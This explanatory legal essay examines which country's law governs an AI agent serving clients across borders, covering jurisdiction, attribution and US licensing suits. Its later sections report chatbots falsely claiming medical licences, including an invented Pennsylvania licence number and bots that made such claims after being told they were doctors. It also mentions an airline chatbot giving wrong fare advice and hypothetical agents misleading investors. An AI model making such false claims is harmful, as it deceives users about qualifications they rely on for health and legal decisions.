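# Which Country's Law Governs an AI Agent That Serves Clients Across Borders

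## Who may regulate, which court decides and whose law applies

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for example by booking, buying, advising or writing to others, with little step-by-step instruction. The company that offers the service (the supplier) can sell it from one country and run it on computers in another, while the person or business the agent acts for (the client) is in a third. The agent may also write to, pay or harm people elsewhere who have no contract with either of them (third parties).

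No worldwide law covers such a service. Each country has its own rules on professional licences, consumer contracts, compensation for harm, employment and, in a growing number of places, AI. The question of which country's law governs the agent therefore has no single answer. It also combines four questions that lawyers treat separately: who may regulate the activity, which court may hear a dispute, which country's law that court will apply, and whether anyone can enforce the outcome abroad.

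Private international law, also called conflict of laws, covers which court decides a dispute and whose law applies, but not who may regulate. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, defines the field by its central task of determining whose law applies to cross-border private relationships such as contracts or torts (wrongs outside contract, like a careless injury). The rules are mostly national or, in Europe, made by the EU, so a judge in Vienna and a judge in Toronto may reach different answers on identical facts.

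### A company in Toronto

Suppose a company in Toronto sells a general-purpose agent for €30 a month and runs it on servers it rents in Ireland. Every client accepts terms under which Ontario law governs the contract and the Toronto courts hear any dispute. One client lives in Vienna and another in New Jersey.

The agent gives the Vienna client wrong advice on the dose of a medicine, which causes €4,000 of injury. It hires a freelancer in Portugal for €300. It also mistakenly cancels the bookings of a guesthouse in Poland, which loses €20,000 and has no contract with the company or the client. These are ordinary sums, and a person with a €4,000 injury cannot spend much on lawyers in two countries.

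Regulatory authority is a state's power to make its public rules, such as licensing, bind a person or activity. A medical board in New Jersey uses it when it decides who needs a licence to treat patients there. Court jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a dispute. An Austrian judge has to settle whether she may hear a claim against a company with no office in Austria before she considers the claim itself. Applicable law is the law a court uses to decide a private dispute. It may be another country's, so the same judge might apply Ontario statutes. Enforcement abroad means asking another country to give effect to a decision, as the Vienna client would have to do after winning if all the company's money were in a Toronto bank.

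Whose law applies can decide a case even when the court has jurisdiction. *The Public-Private Distinction in the Conflict of Laws* (Dodge, 2008) describes an Illinois resident's suit over an injury in Mexico. The American court had jurisdiction, but Illinois's own conflict rules led it to apply Mexican law. Illinois law would have reduced the damages of a victim who was partly to blame, but Mexican law gave such a victim nothing, so the defendant won.

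A single act can involve several authorities and more than one country's law. Suppose the Vienna client sues over the wrong dose. An Austrian court might hear the case and apply Ontario law to part of it, the Austrian health authorities might ask whether the advice needed a licence, and an Ontario court might later decide whether the client can collect, all without contradicting one another.

The example raises at least these questions:

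- Does the company need a licence to give advice on medicines, and if so from which country or state?
- Which country's consumer rules protect the client in Vienna, and can the company's terms take that protection away?
- In which court, and under whose law, can the client claim the €4,000?
- Where can the guesthouse sue for its €20,000, and whose law decides whether it wins?
- Does any country's labour law cover the €300 job in Portugal?
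- Which AI and data protection laws reach a Canadian company with rented servers in Ireland?
- Could Austria or New Jersey keep the service out without breaking a trade treaty?
- If a court in Vienna or Warsaw orders the company to pay, will Ontario make it pay?

Several of these also depend on whether the law treats the agent's acts as the company's or the client's.

### Connecting factors

A legal rule ties a case to a country through a single fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor. Different kinds of rule use different facts, which is the main reason the answers diverge.

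| Connecting factor | Where it lies in the example | Rules that commonly use it |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment: the place from which the supplier carries on its business through a stable organisation | Toronto, on the face of it | Country-of-origin rules, under which the supplier's home country regulates the service; rules that let people sue a company at home |
| Client's residence | Vienna; New Jersey | Consumer protection; many privacy statutes; client-location rules, under which the place where the client is regulates the service |
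| Place of damage | Vienna for the injury; Poland for the lost bookings | Liability outside contract; rules on which court may hear such a claim |
| Place of work | Portugal | Labour law |
| Server location | Ireland | Few rules by itself |

Server location comes last because a supplier can move its software between data centres overnight without the client or the guesthouse noticing. Svantesson's *AI and Private International Law* illustrates how hard it can be to locate an AI tool's training, using the example of an Italian company that develops a tool on cloud servers in the United States and Singapore, with staff in India and Nigeria. One can look for a centre of gravity, or say that the training happens in all of these countries at once. Svantesson thinks that only a lawyer would imagine it has one specific location.

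The place of damage can also point to several countries, though it looks like a firmer test. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2024), from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental body that works on common rules in this field, describes the European position. For harm done over the internet, the EU's Court of Justice has let an injured person sue in every country where part of the harm occurs and claim that part in each. Lawyers call this the mosaic approach. Another test lets the injured person sue where their life is centred. This is less of a problem for the guesthouse, because its rooms are all in one place.

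Public statutes often specify which connection to a state or country makes them apply. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), in an article for American lawyers, contrasts two California statutes. A ban on the use of tracking devices binds only a person or entity "in this state", while the online privacy statute covers any commercial website that collects personal information about consumers who live in California, wherever its operator is located. The state's wiretap law uses a third test, whether someone sends or receives the communication in California.

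When a statute doesn't specify what connection to a country makes it apply, judges decide, and their answers change over time. Dodge traces this through the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. In 1909 the US Supreme Court held that the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful, so the statute did not apply to an American company's conduct in Central America. By 1945 a federal appeals court was applying it to agreements that foreign companies made abroad, if the companies intended to affect US imports and did so. From 1976 some courts weighed American interests against those of other countries. Congress never amended the statute to choose an approach.

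International law does little to stop the overlap. According to Baker McKenzie, countries mostly accept that their police and courts must stay within their own territory, but they have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on the laws they may pass. Svantesson adds that states claim jurisdiction widely and are reluctant to enforce one another's judgments. He uses the term "hyper regulation" for when so many laws cover someone at once that compliance becomes impossible while the risk of enforcement stays real. The Toronto company may not be in that position yet, but with clients in forty countries it could be.

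### Why a court will apply foreign contract law but not a foreign licensing law

The four questions matter more because courts cannot apply every country's rules. A court can apply almost any country's private law, but generally not another country's public law, meaning the rules by which a state taxes, punishes and licenses.

Dodge describes the difference as one between "which" and "whether". In a tort case, a court asks which country's law applies and, if its conflict rules point to foreign law, decides the case under that law. In an antitrust case, it asks only whether its own statute covers the facts, and dismisses the claim if it does not. For example, buyers of vitamins in Australia, Ecuador, Panama and Ukraine sued an alleged price-fixing cartel in the United States. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that American law did not apply to their claim. It did not consider deciding the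 case under Australian law, although Australia lets private buyers sue over price fixing.

Courts treat private and public claims differently for separate reasons. For private claims, the early American explanation was that a wrong creates a debt under the law of the place where it happens, and that the debt follows the wrongdoer into other countries' courts. Judges later abandoned this theory but kept the practice. For public claims, the leading explanation rests on sovereignty. The UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023) explains that a claim for taxes extends the power of the state that imposed them, and that one state may not exercise that power on another's territory unless a treaty allows it.

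In that case, the Danish tax authority alleged that fraudsters had made 4,590 false applications for tax refunds and had taken about £1.44 billion. It sued in London, and the defendants replied that an English court may not collect Danish tax. The judges let the claim go ahead, reasoning that no tax had ever been due and that Denmark was asking for its money back as any victim of fraud could. By contrast, a court outside Austria would not enforce a fine on the Toronto company for giving medical advice without an Austrian licence, because only a state can impose a fine.

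The bar on enforcing foreign public law does not stop a court from taking that law into account. English judges once refused to uphold a contract to ship jute bags from India to South Africa because the deal broke Indian export rules. Similarly, a judge in Toronto could give some weight to the agent's advice being unlawful in Austria, without collecting anything on Austria's behalf.

Dodge finds most of the reasons for the bar weak. He argues that foreign tax or competition law is no harder to read than foreign contract law, and that a flat refusal to help offends another state more than an occasional finding that its law goes too far. He accepts only reciprocity as a reason, since a state may want to withhold help until the other state offers the same. That would justify turning away foreign governments, but not private people who sue under foreign public law. His policy argument is strong,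 but it has not persuaded the courts. The UK judges restated the rule without dissent fifteen years later, and Canadian courts have refused to enforce American tax judgments. A regulator in Vienna or New Jersey therefore has to rely mainly on what it can do at home, unless a treaty lets it do more.

### What a governing-law clause cannot do

The clause that names Ontario law settles only which contract law applies between the company and its client, and even that only in part, because consumer, privacy and competition laws can apply whatever the parties have agreed. The most common mistake in this area is to assume that the clause settles everything above. Baker McKenzie reports that courts in most countries accept such clauses, and it advises online businesses to include one.

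A choice-of-law clause has no effect on licensing. A client cannot waive New Jersey's power over medical practice, any more than two drivers can agree to ignore a speed limit. The European Union's *Rome I Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), which EU courts use to determine the law of a contract, lets the parties choose that law but explicitly excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters". Even for contracts, Article 9 of the regulation preserves overriding mandatory provisions, which are rules that a country regards as crucial to its public interests and that apply whatever law otherwise governs the contract.

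The clause also cannot bind the guesthouse, which never saw it. For claims outside contract, EU courts apply *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II. Article 14 lets people choose the law for such a claim after the harm has happened. They can choose beforehand only if they are all in business and negotiated the agreement freely. Either way, the choice may not prejudice the rights of third parties. So even if a company's lawyer is right that "our contracts are under Ontario law", that does not determine which law governs the Polish owner's claim for her €20,000.

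The promise of Toronto courts has the same limit, because a court deciding whether it can hear the guesthouse's claim will apply its own rules. EU countries share only some of these rules. Treppoz (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that French and Italian courts apply the same EU regulation when the defendant is in a member state. When the defendant is outside the EU, national rules generally apply, with exceptions that include some consumer claims. So where the guesthouse files its claim against a company in Toronto may affect whether the claim is heard.

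### A layer that the AI debate has mostly skipped

Specialists in private international law have been somewhat impatient with the debate on AI, most of which has concerned substantive rules, such as what a supplier must test or disclose and who is liable for harm. Svantesson writes that the cross-border side has had "comparatively little attention" and recalls that the same happened with data privacy. Lawmakers argued for years over the content of privacy rules, and noticed the cross-border problem when enforcement abroad disappointed them.

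Fossati, in *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU*, finds the questions of which court decides and whose law applies "completely neglected" in the EU's new rules on AI and on defective products, although the companies and users involved are often in different countries. *The EU AI Act and Private International Law* (2024), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, notes that the AI Act defines its own reach, including over suppliers outside the EU, but doesn't refer to private international law. The Act lets an injured person complain to a supervisory authority but provides no legal basis for going to court, so anyone who wants compensation has to rely on older, general rules.

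Svantesson doubts that AI adds much that is new. He expects courts to search for connecting factors as they did for websites, and disputes to become more familiar as AI output comes to resemble human output. The Hague Conference (HCCH) is less sure. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (HCCH, 2026) lists open problems with contracts made by automated systems, including how to locate the parties, what should tie a contract to a country when nobody has chosen a law, and how far consumer rules limit that choice. Svantesson's view is more convincing on the Toronto facts, where everyone involved has an address and the difficulty is that there are five or six of them. It would be harder to defend if two agents made a contract and nobody could tell whom they were acting for.

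Scholars have begun to address the subject, but governments are moving more slowly. Pinheiro (2026), in *Law Applicable to International AI Torts, A Note on a Forthcoming Contribution*, previews a chapter on AI torts due in May 2027 and treats existing EU instruments as the main source of answers. In March 2026, the Hague Conference's members told its staff to keep monitoring AI and automated contracting, "subject to available resources", and to report in 2027 (HCCH, *Conclusions & Decisions*, 2026). The Conference has separate expert groups on central bank digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens, but none on AI.

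## Working out who supplies the service, and from where

To work out which country's law governs something an AI agent did, a lawyer first has to know whose act it was. Most connecting factors, such as the supplier's establishment or the client's home, belong to a person. The agent has neither in law, because it is not a legal person. It can't own the money to pay for an injury, hold a licence or become a party to a contract. Lawyers therefore attribute its acts to a person or a company.

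Working out who supplies an AI agent's service, and from where, is not always easy. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who has three AI agents research a market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors, without supervising any of them. One may break websites' terms of use, another may copy a patented design and the third may mislead the investors. Nobody can sue the agents, and Kolt considers it a challenge to hold the founder liable for what the agents did on their own.

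The difficulty of identifying the supplier does not let a business avoid liability by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket. A British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

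### Four candidates

The person behind an agent's act could be the developer of the underlying model, the supplier of the agent, a business that uses the agent to serve its own customers, or the client. Suppose the Toronto company rents its language model from an American developer. The developer shaped how the model behaves but has promised the Vienna client nothing, so it is unlikely to be a party to any contract the agent concludes, though it might still be liable for a faulty model. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

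The Toronto company has a closer link because it sells the service, decides which tools the agent can use and collects the €30. The client gives the instructions and gets the benefit. The example has no deploying business. If the client had reached the same agent through a Viennese pharmacy's website, under the pharmacy's name, she would probably have a claim against the pharmacy, and most of the dispute would be Austrian.

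Someone can also run a freely available model on her own computer and connect the tools herself. She is then her own supplier, and nobody has sold her the agent's service.

The tests for choosing among the candidates are mostly common sense. Lawyers look at who made a promise, who put the agent to work, who could control it, who benefited, and whom the other side reasonably thought it was dealing with. The answer can differ from one act to the next:

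- The advice on the medicine dose was part of the service that the company sold, so it is the company's act.
- The agent hired the Portuguese freelancer on the client's behalf, so the contract is probably hers.
- The cancelled bookings fit neither pattern, since the client did not ask for the cancellations and the company had no dealings with the guesthouse.

If the act is the client's, the guesthouse's opponent lives in Austria, inside the EU, but if it is the company's, the opponent is in Canada.

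### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law

The most widely agreed text on attribution comes from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model statutes that countries can enact. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. Article 7 provides that:

1. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, and that procedure applies between them.
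2. If they have not, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to deny attribution.
4. Other rules of law decide what follows from attribution, including who has to pay.

UNCITRAL's guide identifies the user as the person with the strongest link to the action, who is not necessarily the company that runs the system. The factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. The user need not know what the system was doing at each step.

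On these factors, the client in Vienna hired the freelancer. The company had more control over the agent, but the client put it to work and gets the result. The company's terms can't change that for the freelancer, who never agreed to them. If both sides had accepted the rules of a platform where the hire took place, any attribution procedure in those rules would take precedence. Article 7 also doesn't prevent the client from claiming against the company for supplying an agent that hired someone she did not want.

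An optional provision, Article 8, limits this result. If the agent had offered €30,000 for the €300 job, the freelancer could not rely on the offer where the client could not reasonably have expected it and the freelancer knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

The model law covers only the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts, so it helps little with the guesthouse, whose bookings were contracts with its own guests. It probably does not cover the medical advice either, since UNCITRAL distinguishes automated contracting from the supply of AI services. But the guide suggests that countries could draw on the same principles outside contracts.

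### The European Law Institute's rules

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes legal reforms, has gone further for consumers. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover the design and supply of the assistant, the contracts it makes and the supplier's liability to third parties. The rules distinguish the consumer's contract with the assistant's supplier from her contract with the business the assistant deals with. In the example, the first contract is with the Toronto company and the second is with the freelancer.

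The European Law Institute's final rules put less of the risk of an assistant's unexpected decisions on the consumer than its earlier proposal did. Under the first principle of the *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making* (2023), even a decision that nobody had anticipated bound the consumer, who could then claim against the assistant's supplier. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that Article 22 of the final rules limits when the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if they depart from reasonable expectations. Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant is about to do, or opt out altogether.

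The change matters more across borders than at home. Under the 2023 approach, the client would owe a freelancer in Portugal €300 and have to recover it from a company in Toronto, which few people would attempt. Article 22 can spare her that, but the freelancer may then go unpaid. Sophia Tang of Wuhan University raised this unfairness to traders at the webinar, and a European Commission official, Dirk Staudenmayer, warned that some of the rules might go too far. The control in Article 6 seems the better protection, because a client who has seen and approved the hire has little reason to complain.

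The wording of a rule can also change which country it points to. *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) attributes automated decisions to the "operator". If that means whoever runs the system, it points to Toronto, while UNCITRAL's "person who uses the system" points to Vienna.

Businesses can settle the matter between themselves by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) assigns the legal effects to the party using the system and offers four ways of treating unexpected outcomes. According to this working draft, which the institute has not adopted, such a term works only between the parties. A clause in the Toronto company's terms treating every act of the agent as the client's own would therefore not stop the guesthouse from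 suing the company.

### Why attribution does not settle the applicable law

Neither UNCITRAL's text nor the institute's specifies which country's law a court should apply. Article 7 has no force until a country enacts it as part of its own law, and even then a foreign court will apply it only if that court's conflict rules select that country's law. According to the HCCH, recent texts, including the institute's, leave open questions such as how to treat automated contracts that involve countries with different rules.

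The reasoning can look circular, because a court needs to know who the parties are to find the applicable law, but needs a law to decide who they are. Under the Rome I Regulation, EU courts avoid this by assuming that the contract is valid, finding the law that would govern it, and using that law to decide whether a contract exists. For the freelancer's contract, if nobody chose a law, that would normally be Portuguese law, because he provides the service and lives in Portugal. The client could still rely on Austrian law to show that she never consented, if judging her conduct by Portuguese law would be unreasonable.

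This works as long as the court sees the agent as a tool through which the client spoke. If the court instead compares the agent to a human representative, it must decide whether an agent can bind the person it acts for. Rome I excludes that question, so national conflict rules apply. UNCITRAL and the institute both treat the system as a tool, and for now that is also the simpler course for a court.

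### Where a supplier has its establishment

The supplier of the service itself is the Toronto company, which promises it and takes the money. EU law locates such a company by its establishment. The European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), known as the E-Commerce Directive, governs online services. Recital 19, in its preamble, draws on the case law of the Court of Justice to explain that a company is established where it actually pursues an economic activity through a fixed base for an indefinite period. A company that sells through a website is not established in a place merely because the site's technology is there or people can open the site there. If a company has several establishments, the relevant one is where it provides the service in question from. If that is unclear, the relevant place is the centre of the company's activities for that service.

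A recital only helps to interpret a directive, but the definition in Article 2 also provides that the technical means needed to supply a service do not in themselves amount to an establishment.

The Irish servers therefore do not make the Toronto company an Irish supplier. Its managers, staff and accounts are in Toronto, and it only rents the servers in Ireland. The directive covers only suppliers established in the EU, so the company can't rely on the country-of-origin rule to be regulated by Ireland instead of Austria.

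The drafters were thinking of websites, which display what people have decided to sell. An agent gives the advice and makes the bookings itself, which could be a reason to locate the economic activity where the software runs. That reason is weak for the Toronto company, because its people set the price, choose the agent's limits and deal with complaints. It would be stronger for a company with no staff, whose agents ran everything from a data centre. A court would then have to look to wherever the owners made their decisions, and it might find little economic activity there.

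### Why server location is a poor test

If server location determined the governing law, a supplier could choose its regulator by choosing a cloud region, then switch regions when the rules tightened. Cloud systems also move work between data centres to balance load or recover from faults, so the governing law could change during a conversation without anyone intending it.

The server test works even less well for agents, because they seldom do a whole task in one place. They call tools, sending requests to other services such as search engines, calendars and payment systems. If the Vienna client asks for someone to translate a leaflet, the agent's software in Ireland might send her request to a language model in Virginia, check her calendar on a server in Finland, search a freelance platform hosted in the Netherlands and pay through a processor in Luxembourg. Under a server test, there would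 be no reason to choose any one of these five countries over the others. Under the establishment test, the agent's service is supplied from Toronto.

The tool calls still have legal effects. The platform and the payment processor are suppliers too, each with its own establishment and terms. When the agent accepts the platform's terms, it may commit the client to a contract she has never read, governed by Dutch law. If the platform sends the job to the wrong person, the claim against it falls under those terms, not the company's Ontario clause. Each call can add another contract, with its own parties and law, but it does not change where the agent's supplier is located.

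Server location matters for some legal purposes. Irish police can seize a machine in Ireland no matter who owns the business, and rules on sending personal data abroad depend partly on where the data goes.

### If an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts

Suppose the Toronto company sets up an Irish subsidiary, and the terms for European clients name the subsidiary as the contracting party. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, so the Vienna client has a new supplier even if the agent, the price and the servers stay the same. Whether that supplier has its establishment in Ireland depends on what it does there.

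| Facts | The Vienna client's supplier | Its establishment |
|---|---|---|
| The Toronto company signs and rents servers in Ireland | Toronto company | Toronto |
| The Toronto company signs and an Irish subsidiary only advertises | Toronto company | Toronto, where the service comes from |
| The Irish subsidiary signs and its Dublin staff run the European service | Irish subsidiary | Ireland |
| The Irish subsidiary signs but has only a registered address | Irish subsidiary | Open to dispute, because the activity is in Toronto |

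With real staff in Dublin, the subsidiary is an EU supplier and can invoke the country-of-origin rule against Austrian regulators, within that rule's limits. The client also benefits, because an Austrian judgment against an Irish company can be enforced in Ireland under EU rules, so she no longer needs an Ontario court to collect. As a consumer, she could probably sue in Vienna either way, because EU rules allow that even against a company outside the EU if it directs its business to Austria.

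She may also lose out, because the Toronto parent is no longer party to her contract and its position becomes more like that of the American model developer. If the subsidiary has little money, she will need a separate legal ground for claiming against the parent, such as its own carelessness in building the agent. The guesthouse still suffers its loss in Poland, but now has a third possible defendant.

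Clients outside Europe may notice no change. If the New Jersey client's terms still name the Toronto company, the same agent on the same servers has a supplier in Canada for that client and one in Ireland for European clients.

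## Professional licences in the United States, where the client's location decides

The Toronto company is established in Canada whichever client it serves, but American licensing boards mostly apply the client-location rule. In telehealth, meaning medical care by video, phone or message, for example, a doctor in Boston who advises a patient by video practises medicine where the patient is. If the patient is in New Jersey, the doctor needs a New Jersey licence as well as a Massachusetts one.

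Which state's rules apply depends on where the patient is during the consultation, not where he lives. If someone from Utah calls his doctor from a hotel in Newark, New Jersey's rules apply. A doctor can ask each patient at the start of a call where he is. The supplier of an AI agent may know only the client's billing address, although the agent could ask the same question.

States defend the rule as protection for people in their territory. A board that grants a licence can revoke it, and a patient who gets bad advice has a local office to complain to. The rule burdens specialists, since one with patients in thirty states needs thirty licences. The EU chose the country-of-origin rule for telemedicine instead.

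### The Third Circuit's decision of August 2026

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld New Jersey's version of the rule on 31 August 2026 in *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*. Judge Hardiman (2026) gave the court's reasons.

The plaintiffs had a sympathetic case. Shannon MacDonald, a cancer specialist in Massachusetts, had treated an 18-month-old boy for a rare cancer. He is now a teenager in New Jersey, and his family wants to consult her by video if his yearly scan shows something new. Paul Gardner, a neurosurgeon in Pittsburgh, wanted to discuss treatment with New Jersey patients without making them travel. By the plaintiffs' account, a New Jersey licence costs an out-of-state doctor $550 and takes about three months. A quicker route under the Interstate Medical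 Licensure Compact, an agreement among states, costs $700 and takes weeks. New Jersey had relaxed these requirements during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the plaintiffs alleged that this caused no harm.

The doctors relied mainly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, arguing that New Jersey required a licence when they wanted only to talk. Hardiman accepted part of this argument. He reasoned that advice is speech and that the statute restricts it by its content, because an unlicensed doctor breaches the statute by conveying a diagnosis.

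Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive. New Jersey tried to avoid it by arguing that it regulates professional conduct and limits speech only incidentally. The US Supreme Court ruled out that argument earlier in 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The case concerned Colorado's ban on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, as the state applied it to a counsellor who only talks to her clients. Under *Chiles*, a law does not escape scrutiny merely because it mostly covers conduct.

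The same decision also helped New Jersey. It leaves room for a less strict test where states have long restricted a kind of speech, and it distinguishes Colorado's law, which favoured one viewpoint, from licensing laws, which address who is qualified to practise. Hardiman therefore turned to history. Henry VIII gave London's physicians a licensing charter in 1518, New York and New Jersey licensed doctors before the American Revolution, and by 1898 every state did. He acknowledged that officials seldom enforced the early American laws, and that most states repealed theirs in the first half of the nineteenth century before bringing them back. In his view, the early history does not settle the constitutional question, but more than a century of uniform practice since then favours licensing.

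He then tested the rule under intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The doctors did not dispute New Jersey's interest in competent medicine, its qualifications or its background checks. They objected to repeating the paperwork and paying again, and the court considered that burden too slight for the rule to fail the test.

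The other claims failed more quickly. The rule does not discriminate against doctors from other states, because a doctor in Newark needs the same licence as a doctor in Boston. The boy's father also claimed a right to direct his son's care, but could not yet sue on that ground because only one scan had ever required MacDonald's advice.

Sean McBride, in *Challenging the Constitutionality of Licensure Requirements Imposed by California and NJ*, reads *Chiles* the other way. He is a plaintiff in a parallel suit against California's rule, and the suit has reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argues that requiring an out-of-state doctor to hold a full licence for a video consultation is plainly an unconstitutional restriction on speech. The Third Circuit agreed that the rule restricts speech by content, so they disagree about how much weight the long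 history of licensing deserves. If the Ninth Circuit sides with him, the rule for medical advice could differ between the two circuits.

The decision leaves an AI supplier some room to argue. The burden on MacDonald was slight because she could get a New Jersey licence within weeks. An AI agent cannot get one, so for the Toronto company the rule is in effect a ban unless a licensed person gives the advice. New Jersey would reply that licensing exists to check competence and nobody has checked the agent's, which seems the stronger argument. But the court did not decide how far medical licensing may restrict other kinds of speech, because both sides agreed that it covered the doctors' advice.

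### Pennsylvania's suit over an invented licence number

MacDonald and Gardner held licences somewhere, but Pennsylvania is testing what happens when no human holds one. On 1 May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, a Californian company whose platform, Character.AI, lets people create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, which the site described as a doctor of psychiatry with the user as her patient. He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could.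 It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to have practised for seven years. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which does not belong to any valid Pennsylvania medical licence.

Pennsylvania has no statute on AI in health care (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine*, 2026), so the state relied on its general Medical Practice Act. Section 422.10 prohibits anyone but a medical doctor from practising medicine, purporting to practise it, or claiming to be authorised to practise it, through a title such as "physician" or in any other way. The complaint focuses on the title of psychiatrist and the false number. Section 422.38 lets the medical board seek an injunction without showing that anyone was harmed. If the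 court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop until it has a licence, so an order against a chatbot would be permanent.

A user created Emilie, but the state sued the company for letting the character pose as a doctor, in effect attributing the chatbot's words to the company.

The complaint gives little explanation of why a Pennsylvania court has power over a company incorporated in Delaware and run from California. It cites the provision that sends the state government's own suits to the Commonwealth Court, but that determines only which Pennsylvania court hears the case, not whether an outside company has to answer there. It cites no long-arm statute, the kind of law under which a state's courts claim power over people elsewhere. The argument has to rest on the facts that the company markets the service nationwide, people in Pennsylvania can use it, and the investigator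 was in Harrisburg when he did. This is probably enough for a state enforcing its own licensing law, though courts examine the supplier's ties more closely when private plaintiffs sue. The court might still want to hear about ordinary Pennsylvania users, and the complaint counts about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie without separating them by state.

Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and meant for entertainment, and that it tells users this through notices in every chat. According to the law firm Dechert, part of the company's argument is that a user who knows a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would be a good defence against an injured user, but a weak one under the Medical Practice Act, which prohibits claiming to be authorised to practise medicine whether or not anyone believes the claim.

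The company could argue more persuasively that a role-played psychiatrist doesn't claim a licence any more than an actor in a hospital drama does. But the investigator asked a factual question about his own state and got a factual answer that included a number. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that disclaimers can even hurt a company by showing that it knew the law.

The Third Circuit's decision does not bind Pennsylvania's own courts on the constitutional question, but it makes the state's position easier to defend. A false claim to hold a licence is also less likely to be protected than MacDonald's sincere advice, since the First Amendment has long allowed governments to prohibit fraud. The state is seeking an immediate order to stop the conduct, but no damages. In late June 2026, Cooley described the suit as pending and thought it too early to say whether other states would follow.

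Chatbots on platforms other than Character.AI also claim to hold professional licences. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested ten companion and role-playing chatbots, and five gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same conditions. Replika's chatbot first declined to give medical advice, but gave a false number after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. A supplier of a general-purpose agent can evidently prevent such claims, but it has to do so even when the client asks for them.

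### Legal advice without a claim to be a lawyer

An assistant may do the work of a licensed professional without claiming to be one, which is the issue in the complaint Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court in March.

Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claim. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her she had signed those rights away. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT then helped her ask the court to reopen it. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the insurer also accuses her of going on to file dozens of motions with no legitimate purpose. The insurer wants OpenAI to pay the cost of fighting them.

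Illinois law prohibits anyone without an Illinois licence from practising law "within this State", and Illinois courts have long defined the practice of law to include "all advice to clients". The insurer argues that ChatGPT's research, analysis and drafting fit that definition. The insurer is incorporated in Iowa with its main office in New York, and OpenAI is a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco, but the insurer's complaint ties the dispute to Illinois through the original lawsuit, a settlement under Illinois law and OpenAI's marketing to users there.

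In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT does not practise law and "is not a lawyer", as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports. In the motion, quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, OpenAI argues that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT "as a tool to do so". It also points out that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

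The tool argument is serious. People may plead their own cases or treat their own colds, and the publisher of a legal handbook does not practise law when a reader uses it. But a handbook does not read a reader's settlement and draft a motion to escape it. The closer software comes to doing that, the more its work resembles a lawyer's. OpenAI's defence therefore suits a search tool better than an agent that would also file the motion.

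Pennsylvania has the easier case to prove, because it can point to a false statement. The insurer has to persuade a court that useful, individual help is itself unlicensed practice. If the insurer succeeds, a supplier could not solve the problem by teaching its agent never to claim a licence.

### Bans and supervised exemptions

While courts apply old licensing statutes to chatbots, legislatures have been writing new ones that treat the same kind of product in opposite ways. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025 through House Bill 1806. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

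Utah has given ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, a supervised exemption through what the state calls a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah statute behind the agreement gives a company some relief from the usual rules if it operates on terms agreed with the state. Cooley contrasts this partnership with Pennsylvania's decision to sue.

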